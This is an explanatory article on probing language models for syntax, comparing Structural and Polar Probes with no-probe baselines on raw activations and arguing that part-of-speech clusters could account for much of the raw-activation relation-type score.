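# No-probe baselines in syntactic probing and the part-of-speech confound

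## What are probes, dependency relations and no-probe baselines?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. It represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers with no labels such as "subject" or "verb". Linguists describe the same sentence as a tree of labelled links between words. Probing methods test how much of this tree a simple calculation can recover from the vectors. A researcher trains a small second model, the probe, on the vectors and scores its predictions against the linguists' annotation. The score is hard to interpret without a comparison. One comparison that requires little computation is the no-probe baseline, which applies the same scoring to the language model's unchanged vectors.

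### From words to vectors

The model first looks up a stored vector for each word, called the layer-0 embedding. If a word is split into several pieces, probing studies usually average the vectors of the pieces. Some models, including BERT, add a code for the word's position, but the embedding contains no information about the neighbouring words. Apart from any position code, "cat" therefore has the same layer-0 embedding in "The cat chases the mouse", where it is the subject, as in "The mouse chases the cat", where it is the object.

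In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) uses the word "bear" to illustrate a drawback of fixed word vectors. The noun and the verb are unrelated but share one vector, which ends up somewhere between the two meanings. Fixed vectors still hold a good deal of information, because training places words that occur in similar surroundings close together, so "cat" lies nearer to "mouse" than to "chases".

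In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer above the first lookup updates every word's vector with information from other words through a mechanism called self-attention. BERT uses the words on both sides. A left-to-right model such as Llama-2 uses only the words that came before, so its vector for "cat" in the example includes information from "The" but not "chases", while its vector for "chases" includes information from both earlier words. These updated vectors are called contextual activations, and they differ from sentence to sentence. BERT-large has 24 such layers and Llama-2-7B has 32, with one vector per word at each. "Raw activations" are these vectors at a chosen layer, before anyone applies a trained transformation to them.

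### Parts of speech and the dependency tree

A word's part of speech (POS) is its grammatical category. A dependency relation is a directed, labelled link from a head word to a word that depends on it. Most of the work on labelled relations uses the scheme of Universal Dependencies, an open project that publishes hand-annotated corpora in many languages. As *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) sets out, the scheme keeps the two kinds of information in separate layers: POS tags belong to the morphological layer and relations to the syntactic one. For the example sentence the annotation looks like this:

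| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | cat | det |
| cat | noun | chases | nsubj |
| chases | verb | (none) | root |
| the | determiner | mouse | det |
| mouse | noun | chases | obj |

The label *det* marks a determiner, *obj* a direct object, and *nsubj* a nominal subject, which Universal Dependencies' *nsubj* page describes as typically the "do-er" of the clause. The verb is the root of the tree, which leaves four links between words.

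Relation existence is whether two words are linked, as "chases" and "mouse" are in "The cat chases the mouse" but "cat" and "mouse" are not. Relation type is which label the link carries. The labels nsubj and obj both join a verb to a noun, so you can't tell them apart from the two words' parts of speech alone. For example, "The mouse chases the cat" has the same five POS tags in the same order and a tree of the same shape, but "cat" and "mouse" have swapped the nsubj and obj labels.

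The tree also defines a distance, the number of links on the path between two words. "Chases" and "mouse" are two places apart in the sentence but one link apart in the tree. The path from the first "The" to "mouse" runs through "cat" and "chases", so it has three links.

### What a probe does

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. A researcher runs sentences through a trained language model, stores the vectors it produces, and trains a classifier to predict an annotated property from them, such as each word's part-of-speech tag. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the classifier does well on sentences it was not trained on, the researcher infers that the vectors contain information about the property.

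Researchers dispute what else a good score shows. Belinkov notes that papers have read good scores as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, its "readability" or the "extractability" of a property, often without defining these words. A good score also doesn't establish that the language model uses the information when it predicts text, because the probe and the model are trained separately. The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that researchers want to know whether a model has learned syntax, but that a probe tests a narrower proxy, namely whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this particular kind of probe can extract.

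The choice of probe therefore amounts to a hypothesis about the form. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, made theirs very specific. They proposed that some linear map of the vector space turns distances between words into distances in the tree. Write $h_i$ and $h_j$ for the vectors of two words. Their difference, $h_i - h_j$, is the edge vector, which stands for the relation between the words. The Structural Probe multiplies the edge vector by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

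$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The probe learns only the matrix $B$. Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the average absolute difference between the predicted and true tree distances, taken over every pair of words in each sentence of an annotated corpus.

Squared distances between word vectors can match the number of links between words in a tree exactly. If "chases" is at the origin and each of the four links is one unit long on its own perpendicular axis, then "cat" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), "mouse" is at (0, 1, 0, 0) and the first "The", one link beyond "cat", is at (1, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting "mouse" from "The" gives (1, −1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 3, the number of links between them. Its ordinary length is about 1.73. Hewitt and Manning chose the square after finding that it worked better in practice, and left the reason open. They also found that accuracy stopped improving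 once $B$ mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in BERT-large.

The Structural Probe cannot distinguish head from dependent, because reversing an edge vector leaves its squared length unchanged. It also doesn't label relations. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) extended it to the Polar Probe, a linear map they trained so that distance indicates whether a relation exists and direction indicates its type.

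### How the scores work

Comparing directions requires cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites, whatever their lengths. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space "cat" minus "The" is (2, 1) and "mouse" minus "the" is (4, 2). Their cosine similarity is 1, as it should be for two det links in a space where direction encodes type. An edge vector of (−1, 2) would have a similarity of 0 to either. Reversing the first subtraction to "The" minus "cat" gives (−2, −1), which has a similarity of −1 to both original vectors, so a study has to subtract in the same order throughout.

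AUC (area under the curve) turns many such similarities into one score for relation type. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of edges with the same label has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different labels. The example sentence has four edges and so six pairs of edges, of which only the two det links share a label. Suppose their similarity is 0.6, that of the nsubj and obj edges is 0.7, and the other four pairs all fall below 0.6. The same-label pair then has a higher similarity than four of the five different-label pairs, so the AUC is 0.8. Random similarities would give 0.5 on average. A real evaluation pools edges from many sentences; Diego-Simón and colleagues used a test set of 10,000 relations. It also uses only pairs of words that the annotation already links, so a high AUC is not evidence that the vectors reveal *which* words are linked.

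To calculate the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the researcher computes the distance between every pair of words and builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the smallest total distance. UUAS is the share of the true links that appear in this tree. For example, a method with no knowledge of grammar might link each word to the next one. On "The cat chases the mouse", it gets The–cat, cat–chases and the–mouse right but links chases–the instead of chases–mouse, so its UUAS is 75%.

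LAS, the labelled attachment score, is stricter: a link counts only if the direction and the label are right as well. If a probe recovers all four links and their directions but calls "cat" the object and "mouse" the subject, its UUAS is 100% and its LAS is 50%. (Universal Dependencies counts words instead of links in its own evaluations, so the correctly identified root, "chases", would raise the figure to 60%.)

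### Why a score needs a comparison

The word-chain method shows why none of these scores should be read alone. The example sentence is short, which makes the method look better than it is, but Hewitt and Manning still measured a UUAS of 48.9% for it on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. A reader who compared that score with zero would wrongly conclude that the method captures about half of English syntax.

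Belinkov asks whether an imaginary probing score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what a cruder method would score. For labels, the crudest method is always to guess the most common one, and even that is right for two of the four links in the example. Other studies compare the score with an upper limit, such as human performance or a dedicated system that learns the task directly from the text.

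Hewitt and Manning's results show how much the interpretation of a probe's score depends on the baseline. Their probe reached a UUAS of 77.0% on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early contextual language model built from recurrent networks. When they replaced that layer with an equally large layer of random, untrained weights, the probe still reached 59.8%. The trained layer therefore scored about 17 points higher than the untrained one, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 77.0% alone.

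### The no-probe baseline and its neighbours

The random layer in that comparison replaces part of the language model and keeps the probe. The no-probe baseline does the reverse. It keeps the trained language model, at the same layer, and drops the trained map. In the Structural Probe's formula this amounts to replacing $B$ with the identity matrix, which leaves

$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

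*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance, under the name "Activation Space", and builds a spanning tree from it in the same way as for a probe. This gives a no-probe score for relation existence. For relation type, the 2024 study computed the AUC from the cosine similarities between raw edge vectors. A model's raw activations could do well on one score and badly on the other.

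A no-probe baseline can still use labels to do more than score the results. AUC uses the annotation only for scoring. But Diego-Simón and colleagues also reported classification accuracy. For this, they averaged the labelled training edges of each relation type into a prototype, then classified each test edge by its similarity to the prototypes. When run on raw activations, this procedure has no trained map, but its prototypes come from labelled examples, so it is closer to a very simple classifier than the name "no-probe" suggests.

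Two other baselines are easy to mistake for this one. The first does involve training a probe, but on layer-0 embeddings, which contain nothing about the rest of the sentence. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, this probe reached a UUAS of only 26.8%, well below the word chain, because each word's vector is fixed. For any choice of $B$, the distance between "cat" and "chases" is the same in every sentence that contains both, whether or not the cat is doing the chasing.

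The other is a probe trained on a randomly initialised model, a network with the usual architecture whose weights have not been trained on text. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a Polar Probe on such a language model. Hewitt and Manning's random layer is a hybrid, because it took ELMo's trained layer-0 embeddings as input and so received real information about words. The two versions often have similar names, but their scores are not interchangeable.

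| Baseline | Source of the vectors | Information from other words | Trained map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-probe | Trained model, chosen layer | Yes, above layer 0 | No |
| Probe on layer-0 embeddings | Trained model, input only | No | Yes |
| Probe on a randomly initialised model | Untrained network | Yes, mixed by random weights | Yes |

The choice of vectors is independent of whether a trained map is applied to them. A researcher can also run no-probe scoring on layer-0 embeddings or on a random network, and each combination gives a different reference point. A no-probe score therefore needs to be reported with its model and layer, because Llama-2's raw activations at layer 2 differ from those at layer 16.

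## What can be predicted from raw activations without a probe?

Raw activations can separate types of grammatical relation well above chance. In their 2024 study of the Polar Probe, Diego-Simón and colleagues ran the probe's type test on the language models' unchanged vectors as a baseline. The vectors reached an AUC of 80%, where chance is 50%. The researchers had not expected this, or that the vectors would beat the Structural Probe, which uses a trained map but reached only 74%. The vectors could encode syntactic relations, but the 80% could also have a simpler explanation. Which is more likely depends on how the study trained and scored its probes.

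### Training the Polar Probe

The Polar Probe consists of one matrix, $B$, and training adjusts it toward two goals at once. The structural loss, $L_S$, is the one that trains the Structural Probe to match tree distances. The angular loss, $L_A$, concerns only pairs that the annotation links. It compares their mapped edge vectors two at a time:

$$L_A = \frac{1}{|\Omega_A|} \sum_{s,\, s' \in \Omega_A} \big( \cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[t(s) = t(s')] \big)^2$$

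Here $s$ and $s'$ are two edge vectors, $t(s)$ is the label of an edge, and $\Omega_A$ is a set of annotated edges from many sentences. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The loss reaches zero only if edges with the same label all point the same way and edges with different labels are perpendicular. Training minimises $L_S + \lambda L_A$, with the weight $\lambda = 10$.

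The two losses conflict whenever a sentence contains the same relation twice. To match the tree distances of "The cat chases the mouse" exactly, each of the four links needs its own perpendicular axis. This puts the two det links at right angles, but the angular loss requires them to be parallel. One compromise is to put "chases" at the origin, "cat" at (1, 0, 0), "mouse" at (0, 1, 0), "The" at (1, 0, 1) and "the" at (0, 1, 1). Both det links are then parallel to the third axis, so the angular loss is zero. Nine of the ten squared distances still equal the tree distances. The exception is the distance between the two determiners, which are four links apart in the tree but have a squared distance of 2.

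This error doesn't affect UUAS. Every true link has length 1 and every other pair of words has a squared distance of at least 2, so the minimum spanning tree is still correct. In principle, a probe can therefore learn labels with little loss in its score for relation existence. Consistent with this, the Polar Probe's UUAS matched but did not exceed the Structural Probe's.

Diego-Simón and colleagues took their sentences from the English Web Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of 254,820 words from weblogs, newsgroups, emails and reviews. They excluded sentences with email or web addresses, leaving 11,827 sentences for training, 1,851 for validation and 1,869 for testing. They analysed layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. This layer is halfway up the two left-to-right models and two-thirds of the way up BERT-large.

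### The scores

| Method | Language model | What the map learned from | AUC for relation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar Probe | Trained | Tree distances and labels | 95% |
| No probe | Trained | (no map) | 80% |
| Structural Probe | Trained | Tree distances only | 74% |
| Polar Probe on a random model | Untrained | Tree distances and labels | 50% |

Averaged across relation types, a same-label pair of edges outranks a different-label pair four times out of five with no probe and nineteen times out of twenty with the Polar Probe. The text doesn't break these figures down by language model.

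AUC depends only on how the similarities rank, so the 80% doesn't show that raw edge vectors have the geometry the Polar Probe is trained to produce. A pair of det edges could have a similarity of 0.3 and still rank above most other pairs. In the study's plots of edge similarities, the pattern of parallel and perpendicular edges was much clearer for the Polar Probe than for the baselines.

The 50% comes from a Polar Probe trained on the same labels, but with the vectors of an untrained network. Labels alone were evidently not enough, so the trained models' vectors must contain something useful that the untrained network's lack. But a model learns about both parts of speech and sentence structure from text, and this comparison doesn't show which of the two accounts for the difference.

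The researchers also reported LAS, a stricter score requiring the right direction and label for each link. The Polar Probe's LAS peaked at layer 16 in all three models, at 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2 and 60.6 for Mistral. The researchers interpreted BERT-large's higher score as a sign that the method works best on masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words from the context on both sides.

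The paper gives no LAS for raw activations. According to the legend in the proceedings version by Diego-Simón and colleagues, the layer-by-layer plots of relation existence, relation type and LAS include only the Polar Probe, the Structural Probe and the Polar Probe on a random model. The published no-probe results therefore cover only relation type at layer 16, where the Polar Probe does best. Raw activations might separate types better at another layer, so 80% may be lower than the best they can do without a probe.

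### What the type test takes from the annotation

AUC uses only pairs that the annotation already links, which makes the test much easier. A 20-word sentence has 190 possible pairs but only 19 links, so nine-tenths of the pairs are excluded before scoring. If a remaining pair consists of a determiner and a noun, its label is rarely in much doubt.

The annotation very likely supplies the direction of each link too. The formulas in the 2024 paper imply that the researchers always subtracted the dependent's vector from the head's. To predict which of two linked words is the head, the Polar Probe compares their edge vector with the average edge vector for the predicted label, and picks the first word in the subtraction if the cosine similarity is positive. This works only if the head also came first in the edges used for the average, and for training edges that information comes from the annotated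 tree. In an appendix to their 2025 follow-up, Diego-Simón and colleagues make this step explicit by multiplying each edge vector by +1 or −1 to encode its direction. They don't state the order for the edges in the AUC test, but training with one convention and scoring with another would make little sense.

The order of subtraction matters because it can distinguish relations that join the same two parts of speech. In "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher", one of the 2024 study's constructed sentences, "boy" is the subject of "reads", and "reads" modifies "book", a relation that Universal Dependencies labels *acl*. Both links join a noun and a verb, but the head is the verb in the subject link and the noun in the *acl* link. Subtracting dependent from head therefore gives a verb minus a noun for the subject link and a noun minus a verb for the *acl* link. If words of the same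 category lie close together, these two vectors point in roughly opposite directions. The test then separates the two labels easily, but it takes from the tree which word is the head, so the vectors did not have to encode that information.

Subtracting in sentence order would leak different information. English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it, so nsubj and obj edges would tend to point in opposite directions for that reason alone. A study could avoid both problems by ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity. The Polar Probe does this when it predicts a label. It picks the average edge vector with the largest absolute similarity, then uses the sign only to choose the head. If the scoring followed the published formulas, its LAS therefore doesn't benefit from the annotation in this way at test time.

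The study's other type measure, balanced accuracy, relies even more on the annotation. It averages the accuracy for each label, so common labels such as det don't dominate. The predictions depend on the prototypes, which the researchers averaged from 10,000 labelled training relations even in the "No Probe" condition. Averaging over many examples cancels much of the variation specific to individual words, so a weak shared direction that barely affects pairwise similarities could be enough to classify edges correctly.

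AUC involves no such averages, so the 80% is the cleaner measure of what is possible without a probe. The methods ranked in the same order on balanced accuracy, so raw activations did better than the Structural Probe on either measure.

### The comparison in the abstract

According to the abstract, the Polar Probe outperforms the Structural Probe "by nearly two folds". This appears to refer to LAS, on which the Polar Probe scored around 90% higher across the layers of Llama-2. If that ratio held at layer 16, the Structural Probe's LAS would be about 33, compared with 62.9 for the Polar Probe.

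The two probes find links equally well, so this whole difference comes from directions and labels, and the Structural Probe was trained on neither. Its loss contains only distances between words of the same sentence, so its training doesn't push det edges in different sentences to point the same way. Within a sentence, it pushes repeated relations toward right angles, as in the example of the two determiners. The researchers still computed cosine similarities between the edges the Structural Probe maps, but any agreement in direction is a by-product.

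That may also be why the Structural Probe scored six points below the raw activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Another possibility is that the probe, which learns only to match tree distances, shrinks or discards dimensions that help tell labels apart. Either way, the Structural Probe is a weak baseline for relation type, because it scores lower than using no probe.

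The Polar Probe improves less on raw activations than on the Structural Probe. Its AUC is 95%, compared with 80% for raw activations and 74% for the Structural Probe, where chance is 50%. The improvement from 80% to 95% is still large, since it removes three-quarters of the ranking errors. However, a probe trained on labels can also learn which parts of speech go with which label, so some of those 15 points may come from better use of word categories rather than from further information about the sentence.

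### Two explanations for the 80%

Diego-Simón and colleagues take the no-probe result as a hint that the raw activations already represent syntactic types. They add that words of the same part of speech likely cluster together in the vector space, which "partially" guides the inference of relations.

The comments are compatible but support quite different conclusions. If the vectors represent relation types, they should distinguish "cat" as a subject from "cat" as an object. Vectors that only group words by category need not contain any information about how a particular sentence links its words, and they can predict the relation label only as far as the two words' categories determine it.

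Vectors that encoded only part of speech would do well on this test. Suppose all nouns had the same vector, all verbs had another, and all determiners had a third. In "The cat chases the mouse", the two det edges would then be identical, and so would the nsubj and obj edges, since each is a verb minus a noun. The only same-label pair would have a higher similarity than four of the five different-label pairs and tie with the fifth. Since a tie counts as half, the AUC would be 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. One five-word sentence isn't representative of English, but the calculation shows that an AUC of 80% is not by itself evidence that the vectors distinguish subjects from objects.

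The 2024 paper doesn't test the part-of-speech explanation. It doesn't report a type score for a method that uses only POS tags or a no-probe score for layer-0 embeddings, and it doesn't break the 80% down by the categories of the linked words. "Partially" could mean nearly all of the 30 points above chance or only a small share of them.

The difference between the two baselines is also less certain than the paper's wording suggests. Diego-Simón and colleagues call the no-probe score "significantly better" than the Structural Probe's but give no error bars. In the checklist that accompanies the proceedings version, they explain that they would have had to train the probes several times and lacked the computing power. But the no-probe score involves no training, so they could have estimated its error bar with little computation by resampling the 10,000 test relations. A six-point gap over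 that many relations is unlikely to be sampling noise, but a second training run of the Structural Probe might have changed its 74% score.

### Predicting which words are linked

For relation existence, the no-probe results come from the 2025 follow-up. Diego-Simón and colleagues used the same corpus, the same three models and the same layer. They built spanning trees as for UUAS, but scored each annotated link separately as found or missed. This let them sort the links by three properties:

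- linear distance, the number of positions between the two words, which is 1 for neighbours;
- depth, the number of links between the head and the root of the tree;
- surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word was to the language model in its context.

They compared the Structural and Polar Probes with raw activations and with a baseline that ignores the language model altogether. This word-distance baseline sets the distance between the words at positions $i$ and $j$ to

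$$|i - j| + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $\epsilon_{ij}$ is a small random number. If the random number always stays below half a position in either direction, every pair of neighbours is closer together than any other pair, and the spanning tree is the same word chain that scored 48.9% on Hewitt and Manning's newspaper text. It recovers every link between neighbours and misses all the rest.

Both trained probes recovered the tree more accurately than the raw activations did, and far more accurately than the word-distance baseline. Much of what they recover therefore goes beyond word order. Their accuracy fell as the two words moved farther apart in the sentence and as the head moved deeper into the tree, but surprisal made little difference.

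These properties are correlated in ordinary text, so the researchers also trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict from all of them whether the Polar Probe would find a given link. Linear distance and depth were the most useful predictors, and surprisal had a weaker and less consistent effect.

For heads at depth 10, the probe was only about as accurate as the raw activations. The probe's accuracy declines with depth, so the most direct interpretation is that the trained map loses its advantage on deeply nested structures. Adjacency may also play a part, because a link deep in the tree can still join two neighbouring words. In constructed sentences where the deeply nested subject stood right next to its verb, raw distances matched both probes, which the researchers attributed to adjacency. They don't separate the two explanations at depth 10 on natural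 text, and links that deep occur only in unusually complex sentences. The result is a reason to check for adjacency in deep structures, but it doesn't show that raw activations represent deep syntax well.

The probes depend on word distance partly because the annotated links in their training data are heavily skewed toward neighbouring words, so a probe can reduce much of its loss by placing neighbours close together. The researchers saw the effect in prepositional phrases, where the Polar Probe had unexpected difficulty on natural text with the *case* relation, which links a preposition to its noun. In "by the cat", "the" stands between "by" and "cat", so a probe that favours neighbours will tend to link "by" to the wrong word.

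### Part of speech and adjacency

Part of speech helps predict a link's label, and adjacency helps predict whether the link exists. In "The cat chases the mouse", all four possible determiner-noun pairs have the same parts of speech, but only two are linked. Adjacency identifies those two because each determiner comes immediately before its own noun. Distance doesn't distinguish the det link between "The" and "cat" from the nsubj link between "cat" and "chases", since both pairs are neighbours, but their parts of speech do.

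A study that reports both scores therefore needs a comparison for each, because a control for one may do nothing for the other. The word-distance baseline gives every pair of neighbours the same distance and gives links no direction, so it can't show how much of the 80% AUC comes from word categories. A label predictor that uses only POS tags can't show how much of a UUAS comes from adjacency, because it is given the links. The separation isn't perfect. Word categories help predict whether a link exists, since determiners almost never link to other determiners, and word order helps predict a link's type, since an English noun before the verb is more likely to be its subject than its object.

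Similar problems arise with relations that aren't syntactic. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) trained Polar Probes on the activations of models that had read short descriptions of, among other things, family trees. These descriptions typically contain sentences such as "Amelia is the mother of James", in random order. They never mention that two people are unrelated, so related people tend to appear close together. To stop the probe from exploiting this, the researchers added a question at the end that listed all the names in a fixed order and took the vectors from that list.

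This removed the adjacency shortcut for relation existence, but there was another shortcut for relation type. For family trees, the probe's type scores were already comparatively high in the early layers. The researchers attribute this to gender cues in the names, which the layer-0 embeddings already contain. For example, "Amelia" can be a mother but is unlikely to be a father, regardless of the description. The names narrow down the label just as a determiner and a noun do in a sentence. When the researchers tested the probes on names absent from training, the scores across the different kinds of description dropped considerably more than when only the wording of the relations changed, but stayed well above a random baseline.

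## How can part-of-speech clusters produce the directions of syntactic relations?

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggested that words of the same part of speech lie close together, and that this helps to predict relations. These clusters are a property of single words, but the AUC for relation type compares edge vectors, each of which involves two words. Vector arithmetic connects the clusters to the edge vectors and shows how weak the clusters can be before the AUC falls.

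### From word clusters to edge directions

Suppose that each word's vector is the average vector of its category plus a deviation specific to that word in that sentence:

$$h_i = \mu_{c(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $c(i)$ is the category of word $i$, $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the mean of all vectors in that category, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. "Noise" only means that this simple model ignores what the term contains, which could include the word's meaning, its position or even its role in the sentence. If word $i$ is the head and word $j$ the dependent, their edge vector is

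$$h_i - h_j = (\mu_{c(i)} - \mu_{c(j)}) + (\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j)$$

The first bracket depends only on the two categories. Every edge with a verb as head and a noun as dependent therefore contains the same vector, the verb mean minus the noun mean, regardless of the words or the relation. If the noise is small and unrelated from word to word, all these edges point in nearly the same direction.

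To see what this does to cosine similarity, assume that the category means are perpendicular and have length one. Without noise, two edges that each join different categories can only have one of five cosines:

| Categories of the two edges | Cosine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same head category, same dependent category | 1 | nsubj and obj (both verb minus noun) |
| One category in common, in the same role | 1/2 | det (noun minus determiner) and an adjective's link to its noun (noun minus adjective) |
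| No category in common | 0 | det and an adverb's link to its verb (verb minus adverb) |
| One category in common, head in one edge and dependent in the other | −1/2 | nsubj and det |
| Same two categories, roles swapped | −1 | nsubj and acl (noun minus verb) |

When a link joins two words of the same category, as when one noun modifies another, the two category means cancel and only noise gives the link a direction.

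Part-of-speech clusters produce one direction for each ordered pair of categories. Relations look distinct to the extent that they join different categories, or the same categories in the opposite order. Clusters alone give nsubj and obj the same direction when both join a verb to a noun.

### An AUC of 0.90 without subjects or objects

A sample of 100 nsubj edges, 100 obj edges and 200 det edges has the same proportions as "The cat chases the mouse". Without noise, all 29,800 same-label pairs have a cosine of 1. Of the 50,000 different-label pairs, 40,000 combine a det edge with an nsubj or obj edge and have a cosine of −1/2. The other 10,000 combine an nsubj edge with an obj edge and have a cosine of 1, the same as same-label pairs.

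A same-label pair outranks 80% of the different-label pairs and ties with the remaining 20%. The AUC is therefore 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, the same as for the single sentence.

Averaging over labels changes little. For nsubj, the calculation compares pairs of nsubj edges with pairs that contain only one nsubj edge. The nsubj pairs outrank the 20,000 that include a det edge and tie with the 10,000 that include an obj edge, so the AUC is 25,000 / 30,000, or about 0.83. The AUC is the same for obj and 1 for det, so the average is about 0.89.

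In a test restricted to nsubj and obj edges, the same vectors would score 0.5. A classifier that compares each edge with the average edge for each label would do no better on these edges, because the nsubj and obj averages are the same. Across all labels, it would label 75% of edges correctly, or 67% with each label weighted equally.

The pooled AUC also depends on how common the easy labels are. With 800 det edges instead of 200, it rises to 0.97, although the vectors contain no more information about grammar. Real text has many more labels and less tidy categories, so neither figure is a prediction for a treebank.

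### Weak clusters are enough

The vectors of real words differ from their category mean by some noise, which may be much longer than the mean itself. Suppose the noise is random, independent from word to word and equally large in all $D$ dimensions, and let $r$ be its average squared length. When $r = 9$, the noise is about three times as long as the category mean.

For two edges with no word in common, the noise terms in the dot product average out to zero. They still lengthen the edges, whose average squared length grows from 2 to $2(1 + r)$. The typical cosine is therefore

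$$\cos(s, s') \approx \frac{\cos\theta}{1 + r}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two edges without noise. All cosines shrink by the same factor, so their order on average stays the same. What can upset the ranking is random variation around these averages, and its standard deviation is less than about $1/\sqrt{D}$. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, that is only 0.016.

The table applies these formulas to the 400 edges of the example, treating the variation as normally distributed.

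| Length of noise relative to category mean | Cosine of two verb–noun edges | Cosine of a verb–noun and a det edge | AUC in 4,096 dimensions | AUC in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

In the third row, the average cosine is 0.10 between two verb–noun edges and −0.05 between a verb–noun edge and a det edge. Both pairs would look almost equally unrelated in a plot of similarities. But the gap of 0.15 is nearly ten times the random variation in 4,096 dimensions, so the AUC stays at its noise-free value. A plot without obvious clusters is therefore no evidence against the part-of-speech explanation.

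The last column matters because real activations don't spread their variation evenly. If dimension $k$ has noise variance $\sigma_k^2$, the number that sets the random variation when the noise is large is not $D$ but the effective number of dimensions:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ equals $D$ when all the variances are the same. If a single dimension holds half of the total variance and the rest is spread thinly across the others, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 4, however wide the model is. Cosines between unrelated edges then commonly reach several tenths, which is more than enough to hide a gap of 0.15.

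### When a few dimensions dominate

Some language models come close to this situation. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and calculated how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity between random words. In XLNet's layer 11, the average similarity was 0.98, and one dimension contributed more than 99% of it. Researchers call a space *anisotropic* when random words have a high average similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel traced this anisotropy to one to five "rogue dimensions", which have averages far from zero and unusually high variance.

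These two properties affect edge vectors differently. In XLNet's final layer, the largest rogue dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero. An offset common to all words makes any two word vectors look alike, but subtracting one word's vector from another's removes it. Differences between words survive the subtraction, so high variance is a reason to distrust an edge-based AUC, while high anisotropy in itself is not.

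To find out what drives the variation in similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimension and recalculated the cosines. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones, so the ranking of word pairs had changed almost completely. This test used word vectors with their offsets intact. They also ran a test closer to the case of edge vectors, in which they subtracted the mean vector, and found that one to three dimensions still dominated the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. No small group of dimensions dominated the early layers. The no-probe AUC comes from layer 16 of larger models, and these results don't show how large the problem is there.

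Llama-2 and Mistral also have massive activations, single values thousands of times larger than the median, and these do extend through the middle layers (Sun, Chen and colleagues, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In Llama-2-7B, they occur in only two dimensions and on only two tokens, the first token in the input and the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2. They appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. In Mistral-7B, they also occur on other punctuation marks and on some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports them in the Qwen family as well.

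For an edge that includes one of these tokens, the two huge values would practically fix the direction. The effect on AUC could go either way. Links from a verb to the first period in the text would all be nearly parallel, which raises the score for the punctuation label without any help from syntax or even from word categories. If the first token is the determiner in "The cat", its det edge would be almost perpendicular to most other det edges, and the score for det would fall. (Where a special start marker precedes the sentence, the marker takes the place of the first token and this second problem largely goes away.)

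A simple remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated over a corpus. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. For edge vectors, only the division has any effect. Because standardisation uses no syntactic labels, a study could report the no-probe AUC before and after it to show how much the score depends on a few dimensions.

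### Evidence that activations cluster by part of speech

The mechanism works only if different parts of speech have different mean vectors. One way to check is to group word vectors without using tags and then compare the groups with the tags. Gupta, Shi and colleagues did this in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (2022), using the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. They averaged each word's vectors over the layers of multilingual BERT and ran k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups around central points.

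Labelling each of the multilingual model's groups with its most common tag gave 72.4% of the words the right tag. English BERT reached 69.1%, and Brown clustering, an older method based on neighbouring words, reached 65.6%. The paper's own method, SyntDEC, compresses the vectors and groups them at the same time, and it reached 77.6%.

This scoring is lenient, since several groups can share a tag. On English text with only 12 tags, Gupta and colleagues also required each group to stand for a different tag. K-means then reached 54.4% accuracy and SyntDEC 65.9%. They concluded that k-means is poorly suited to such high-dimensional vectors. The raw vectors therefore group by part of speech, though far from cleanly, and that is enough for the arithmetic above. Some of the errors also wouldn't affect edge directions much. On the 45 tags, for instance, k-means often confused singular with plural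 nouns, but an edge needs only the broader category.

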